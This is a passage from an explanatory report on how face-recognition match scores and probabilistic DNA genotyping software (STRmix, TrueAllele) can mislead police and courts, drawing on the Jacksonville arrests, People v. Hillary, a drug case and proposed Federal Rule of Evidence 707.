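A correct face match can still lead to a wrongful arrest. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a case in which an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl received two photographs from a man on a dating app. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched FACES, identified the 38-year-old in the photographs and arrested him. But the sender was a known sex offender who had copied them from the arrested man's Facebook page.

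Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts the cost to the innocent man at $45,000. A perfectly calibrated 100% would not have helped him, because the software had correctly identified the face. The police needed to know who controlled the account, which they could not learn by comparing photographs.

### How the number affects an officer's judgment

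Some departments expect an officer or analyst to compare the faces before acting on a match. This check can fail, since the ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% even for professional facial examiners on simulated face recognition tasks. The figure does not measure how much of the error comes from the score.

The ACLU argues that a precise-looking score encourages automation bias. The last section's experiments with confidence labels and citations make this plausible, but none of them involved faces or police officers.

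Researchers could isolate the effect of a score by showing officers the same pairs of faces under randomly assigned conditions: no score, "93% match", or the rank and score of every candidate. Half of the pairs should show different people who look very alike, since searches of large databases produce this kind of false match. The researchers would need to count false matches and missed matches separately, because a warning that only made officers reject more pairs would prevent some wrongful arrests but also lose some correct leads.

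An experiment on faces alone would still leave out important evidence from Dillon's case, where the investigator also had an address, a denial and a witness who had described a regular customer. A second test could give officers a complete case file and record which facts they check after seeing the score. This would show whether a high score only makes two faces look more alike to them or also stops them from looking for evidence that the suspect is innocent.

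### The case for using a match as a lead

Police departments defend face recognition as a way to find a suspect, not to prove guilt. The figures above support this use. A random image in a database of 38.5 million has at best a one in 38.5 million chance of showing the culprit. If the search works, an image it returns has about a one in 40 chance, nearly a million times higher. An investigator with no other leads could check where 39 people were that night, starting with those who live nearby. Dillon's address should have made him one of the last to be checked.

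Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all. The Florida cases show that serious harm can follow from a bad lead, but not whether a ban would do more good than harm, because nobody has counted the crimes that good leads helped solve. They are stronger evidence against allowing an arrest before anyone has properly checked the lead.

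Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that describes results from FACES as "strictly investigative leads" and requires the department to make its own identity determination. But the policy does not define what counts as such a determination. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough, and that this happened in Dillon's case.

According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo lineup. Detroit police had wrongly arrested at least three people after false matches. Under the same rule, Jacksonville Beach police would have needed other evidence to arrest Dillon, and most of what their investigator found pointed away from Dillon. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, go further and ban police use of face recognition.

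A federal court in Kentucky has reportedly ruled against a detective who relied on a face recognition match with no supporting evidence. According to CaraComp, which relies on a report by the news site Digital Today, the detective jailed a Nebraska man over a bad check because of the match, although the man's photographs and the surveillance footage showed clear differences in face shape. The court held that the detective could not leave the question of probable cause to software, and it denied him qualified immunity, which often protects officers from lawsuits. His department's guidelines already barred officers from arresting someone based on a match alone.

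This is one court's decision, and this report relies on a secondhand account of it from a company with an interest in the technology. According to that account, nobody had corroborated the match. Police in the Dillon and Richardson cases could say that they had eyewitnesses, so the ruling may not protect people whom a witness picks from a lineup after a match.

Rules can also cover what an analyst must tell the investigator. The ACLU alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had no written policy requiring its staff to check the quality of a probe image, disclose the number of candidates and their scores, or attach a warning that the result is only a lead. It also alleges that no policy forbade the phrase "93% match". Such rules would take little effort to follow and would give the investigator some of the information that a single percentage leaves out, though not whether the culprit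 is in the database.

Police departments could learn how reliable their scores are by recording how each lead turned out. Biometric Update reports that a new agreement in Daytona Beach, Florida, treats results as leads and requires quarterly reviews of how many people use the system and how many misuse it. But those counts would not show how often a candidate with a score of 93% was the right person. To find that out, police would have to follow up leads that did not end in an arrest as well as those that did, and use evidence other than the face to decide which were correct.

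## DNA software that disagrees about the same sample

Software for analyzing mixed DNA calculates a likelihood ratio, which, unlike a face recognition score, has a fixed meaning. It is how many times more probable the laboratory's data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. Two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, can still give very different ratios for the same sample. In an American drug case, STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if the suspect had not contributed. TrueAllele's figure for the same comparison was at least 1.2 million.

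### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory measures DNA at about 20 places, called loci, where people differ. Everyone has two alleles (versions of the DNA) at each locus, and an instrument shows them as peaks, with heights measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu). When two people have touched an object, their peaks overlap. If one of them left very little DNA, some of that person's alleles may not appear, and stray alleles may appear. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* calls these effects drop-out and drop-in. Most laboratories ignore peaks below a set height, the analytical threshold, because many peaks that low are noise.

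Older methods required an analyst to choose one interpretation of the peaks. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how probable the observed peaks would be under each of many combinations of alleles that the contributors might have.

Suppose a victim has alleles 13 and 14 at one locus, and a suspect has 12 and 15. The sample shows tall peaks at 13 and 14, a small one at 12 and none at 15. Each allele from the second contributor has a 70% chance of showing up. If the suspect is that contributor, allele 12 appeared and 15 dropped out, and the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the contributor is unknown, the software adds up the probabilities for the different pairs of alleles that person could have. In this made-up population, 13 and 14 each account for 20% of alleles, and 12, 15 and 16 for 10% each.

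| Unknown person's alleles | Share of population | Probability of these peaks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 12, with 13 or 14 (hidden under the victim's peaks) | 8% | 0.70 | 0.056 |
| 12 and any other | 10% | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| No 12 | 81% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.086 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.21/0.086, or about 2.4. The software multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so 21 loci with a ratio of 2.4 each would give almost 100 million. If the correct ratio at each locus were 2.0, the total would be only about 2 million. Small errors in the model can therefore become large ones in the final figure.

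The threshold can matter even more. Suppose the sample also has a peak of 30 rfu at allele 15. A laboratory with a threshold of 40 rfu ignores it, and the ratio stays at 2.4. A laboratory with a threshold of 25 rfu counts it, and the ratio rises to about 50, because only 2% of people have both 12 and 15. If the 30-rfu peak is instead at allele 16, which the suspect lacks, counting it lowers the ratio to about 1/50, assuming a stray peak appears there once in 1,000 samples.

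The software reports only a likelihood ratio. To get the probability that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample, someone has to multiply that ratio by the odds based on the other evidence. If that evidence leaves 10,000 equally likely contributors, including the suspect, a ratio of 1,000 gives the suspect a 9% chance of being the contributor. If the chance was already 50%, the same ratio raises it to 99.9%. Even a certain match would not show how the DNA got there.

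### People v. Hillary

In October 2011, someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Oral Nicholas Hillary, who was later charged with the murder, had been in a relationship with the boy's mother and had briefly lived with the boy. According to the judge's *Decision & Order* (Catena, 2016), the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample from the apartment that allowed a comparison, except scrapings from the boy's fingernails, which contained too little information to include or exclude him.

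The laboratory turned to Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, and the court describes the TrueAllele results as inconclusive. A letter from the group that develops STRmix, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Bright and colleagues, 2023), quotes a more detailed account from an email by Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics. Perlin wrote that some loci supported a match, but the others at least canceled out that support, and most runs favored exclusion.

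Prosecutors then sent the data to John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers. His ratio was about 300,000 in favor of Hillary having contributed.

According to STRmix's account of *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, the boy left about 100 times as much DNA as the other contributor. At a threshold of 50 rfu, eleven alleles across three test runs corresponded to Hillary, and no alleles were left unexplained. Cybergenetics quotes an exhibit in which Perlin objects that peaks between 30 and 50 rfu may point away from Hillary, and that STRmix would exclude him at a threshold of 30 rfu. If so, the threshold determined which side the evidence supported. But this claim comes from a competitor, and Catena's decision does not address it.

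Catena accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, but in August 2016 he barred its results from the trial. The state police laboratory had never done an internal validation, in which a laboratory tests a program on samples made with its own methods and equipment, so Buckleton had to choose settings using other sources. For example, he set the rate of stray alleles at zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. He acknowledged that this was not best practice but thought the program would tolerate small inaccuracies. NYC OCME, New York City's medical examiner's office, did run an internal validation before using STRmix 2.7 in casework.

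The prosecution complained that it had not had a chance to present evidence on this point, but the court found in its second *Decision and Order* (2016) that the record did not support this complaint. According to Cybergenetics (2016), the first ruling made the matter moot before the defense experts had signed the nondisclosure agreement they needed to examine the software. Hillary was acquitted at trial.

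The court ruled on whether anyone had shown that STRmix worked on this laboratory's data, and did not decide which program was right. The ratio of 300,000 could not show that STRmix worked on that data.

### The drug case

William Thompson advised the prosecution in the drug case and described it in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). A laboratory had tested a plastic bag that contained drugs, at the defendant's request. Both programs favored the conclusion that he had not contributed DNA to the sample, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson argued that such different figures raise the concern that one or both programs may be untrustworthy.

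The prosecution asked the court to exclude the STRmix result, the first such request that Kalafut and colleagues know of. The court never ruled on the request. In a commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) report that the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and that the defendant accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

Both programs' developers attribute most of the difference to the data each program received. At the laboratory's threshold of 40 rfu, STRmix used 24 peaks from 14 loci. TrueAllele used 210 peaks, ten from each of 21 loci. Two people can have at most 84 different alleles at 21 loci, so at least 126 of those peaks must have been noise or by-products of the test. TrueAllele models this noise instead of discarding small peaks. This lets it use weak signals, but its result then depends on how well it models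 them.

The table shows how much the choices affected the results in later runs on the same data. It gives the ratio in favor of the suspect having contributed DNA, so a smaller fraction is stronger evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

| Program and who ran it | Threshold | Assumed contributors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 rfu | 2 | 1/24 |
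| TrueAllele, as reported in the case | Ten peaks per locus | 2 | 1/1.2 million to 1/16.7 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 90 rfu | 2 | 1/3.35 |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 rfu | 2 | 1/125,000 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 20 rfu | 2 | 1/30.5 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 10 rfu | 2 | 1/4.8 million |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 rfu | 3 | 1/20 |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 10 rfu | 3 | 1/4 |

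With similar input, the two programs gave similar answers. But more data did not always give a stronger result. The ratio was more extreme with 38 peaks at 20 rfu than with 54 at 10 rfu. Kalafut and colleagues counted 11 extra peaks between 25 and 40 rfu, of which four fit the suspect and seven did not.

The published runs by Perlin and colleagues span about seven orders of magnitude. Cybergenetics puts the range at 12 orders of magnitude in its description of a talk on the case, perhaps because the talk also covers a second drug package.

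### Whether to report more than one ratio

Thompson recommended that analysts who use STRmix on samples like this one repeat the analysis with different thresholds and report any significant difference in the ratios. Cybergenetics goes further and argues that courts should see the full range of ratios. The company has a commercial interest in this, because its own program has no threshold for analysts to vary.

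Kalafut and colleagues reject the proposal. A laboratory sets its threshold when it validates its equipment, before it knows which side a result would help. Lowering the threshold may add real alleles or false peaks, and in casework nobody knows which, so an analyst with four ratios can't tell which is best. Lawyers could also pick the ratio that suits them.

Their objection is sound if the aim is to find the right ratio, but Thompson wanted to test how robust the result was. A court could not tell from a range of 1/3 to 1/30 million which figure to believe, but it could see that the strength of the evidence depended heavily on a choice made in advance. A laboratory could reduce the risk of shopping for a preferred figure by fixing a small set of reruns beforehand and reporting all of them for every low-level sample.

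A margin of error from a single run, with one threshold and one number of contributors, does not serve the same purpose. It also caused a separate problem in this case because the analyst reported only the lower bound of the ratio. That is cautious when the evidence points toward a suspect but, as Thompson noted, overstates evidence that points away from one. Kalafut and colleagues reply that STRmix did not offer its users the upper bound. They also refer to a ratio of 0.11 (about 1/9) in the case, which is probably the best estimate behind the reported bound of 1/24.

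### Doubt about the number of contributors

The analyst assumed two contributors because he saw no evidence of a third. Kalafut and colleagues examined the data down to 10 rfu and found no such evidence either, though they point out that this does not rule out a third person. At 10 rfu, assuming three people instead of two changed the ratio from 1/4.8 million to 1/4. Different teams made the two calculations, so other settings may explain part of the difference.

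An analyst can include this doubt in the ratio by averaging the results for two and three contributors:

$$LR = LR_2 \cdot P(2) + LR_3 \cdot P(3)$$

Here *P*(2) and *P*(3) are the probabilities of two and three contributors, given the peaks and assuming the suspect is not a contributor. The table applies this formula to the results at 25 rfu, where *LR*₂ is 1/125,000 and *LR*₃ is 1/20.

| Probability of a third contributor | Combined ratio |
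|---|---|
| 0% | 1/125,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1/17,000 |
| 1% | About 1/2,000 |
| 10% | About 1/200 |

STRmix can treat the number of contributors as unknown, and with that setting it also gave about 1/17,000 for this sample. All of these figures still favor exclusion. But a 1% chance of a third person weakens the evidence by a factor of more than 60, and a reader who sees only the two-person ratio cannot know this.

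The same reasoning applies to doubts that no software setting covers, such as a mislabeled tube. Suppose a ratio of 300,000 means that an innocent person would produce these data by coincidence once in 300,000 cases, and that a laboratory mistake would produce them once in 10,000. If the suspect is innocent, a mistake is then a much more likely explanation than coincidence, and the ratio that accounts for both is only about 9,700.

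### Checking the ratios against known samples

Researchers can test a program's ratios on mixtures made from people whose DNA they know. They run the program for each true contributor and for people who did not contribute. If the two groups are the same size, there should be about ten contributors for every noncontributor among the people to whom a calibrated program gives a ratio of about 10. If there are only two, the program's ratios near 10 are about five times too high.

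Kalafut and colleagues prefer this kind of test to comparisons between programs. They borrow an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. If two weather forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ, but their past accuracy shows which one to believe.

Two calibrated programs can still disagree about a sample, just as the pneumonia estimates with and without a blood test differed although both were calibrated. STRmix, which used 24 peaks, and TrueAllele, which used 210, could both be calibrated. STRmix's likelihood ratio would then be weaker because it used less of the data.

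Very large ratios are hard to check because the errors they rule out should be extremely rare. Averaged over noncontributors, a correct likelihood ratio *LR* equals exactly 1:

$$\sum_E P(E \mid \text{not a contributor}) \cdot LR(E) = \sum_E P(E \mid \text{contributor}) = 1$$

A noncontributor's ratio, averaged over all possible sets of peaks, cannot exceed 1, so at most one noncontributor in 300,000 can get a ratio of 300,000 or higher. Researchers can test this with millions of computer-generated profiles, but they learn little about how the program handles new mixtures if they compare every profile with the same few.

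Strong exclusions are even harder to test. By the same logic, at most one true contributor in 1.2 million should get a ratio of 1/1.2 million or lower, and each test of this requires a real person's DNA in a real mixture. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026) describes a validation of STRmix in 31 laboratories that used 2,825 mixtures. Even four contributors in each would give only 11,300 comparisons with true contributors, about a hundredth of the number needed to expect one such error.

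Simulated mixtures can increase the number of samples tested. But Weir, Buckleton and colleagues (2024), in *Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles*, report that laboratory samples vary more than their simulated ones and that simulation does not remove the need for experiments. Perlin and colleagues report a false-negative rate of one in 222 million for TrueAllele's exclusion in the drug case. They derive this figure from the program's own distribution of ratios, so it would be wrong if the model were wrong.

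The results are fairly good within the range that researchers can test. The 31 laboratories found consistent performance across equipment and mixture types. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* also reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. Perlin and colleagues count eight peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele, with up to ten contributors per mixture, but Perlin is an author of seven.

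### The NIST review

In its June 2021 draft of *DNA Mixture Interpretation: A Scientific Foundation Review*, the US standards institute NIST stated that there was not enough publicly available data to assess the reliability of these methods independently. This does not mean the methods are unreliable. A laboratory may have tested its software thoroughly, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the results.

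NIST received 63 sets of comments, almost 450 pages, and published the final version in December 2024 with newer studies and updated data. In the introduction, NIST warns that if analysts do not properly consider and communicate the difficulties of mixtures, others can misunderstand the strength and relevance of the evidence.

### How people read a ratio or an "inconclusive" result

The best-known misunderstanding of a likelihood ratio is to read it as the odds that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample. "The data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not" becomes "it is 1,000 times more probable that the suspect contributed than that they did not". If 10,000 people were equally likely to be the contributor before the DNA evidence, the suspect's chance is now about 9%, but the mistake makes it seem nearly certain. Weir and colleagues describe guidance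 that helps DNA scientists avoid this mistake in their reports.

They also summarize interviews with 16 American forensic scientists, who thought that a high-level understanding of the statistical model is generally enough for their work and that experts could present results in court more effectively. Experts' opinions of their own testimony do not show what jurors understand. If an expert knows the model only in outline, a lawyer may also struggle to find out in cross-examination how a different threshold would have changed the ratio.

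In Hillary's case, "inconclusive" covered results that mostly leaned toward exclusion, and prosecutors went on to try a second program. A juror or investigator could easily take the word to mean that a test failed. Some laboratories call any ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000 inconclusive. Under that rule, the result for the drug bag would have been inconclusive with STRmix and a strong exclusion with TrueAllele.

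Researchers could test these effects by giving mock jurors the same case file with one of three results: "inconclusive", a ratio of 1/24, or 1/24 along with the ratios from other thresholds. They should ask jurors for both a verdict and the probability that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample, because a juror can reach a sensible verdict after misreading the ratio.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony in American federal courts to be reliable. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to AI output that a party presents without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button".

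The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, and critics found it too broad. The American Association for Justice feared it could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A redraft from May 2026 covers only "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system works. Under its explanatory note, judges are to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. Such validation was missing in Hillary's case.

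The rule would have made little difference to the cases above. Experts presented the DNA results, so Rule 702 would apply in federal court, and New York has its own test. Robert Dillon was arrested in Florida on a warrant, and his case never went to trial. Courts that apply existing tests often admit the software's results. In March 2025, for example, a New Jersey judge refused to exclude STRmix evidence (Lemieux (2025), in *Order*).

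The committee chose not to advance the redraft in May 2026, which meant the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). In October, experts who addressed the committee struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary software use, the law firm Baker Botts reports in *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley writes in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).
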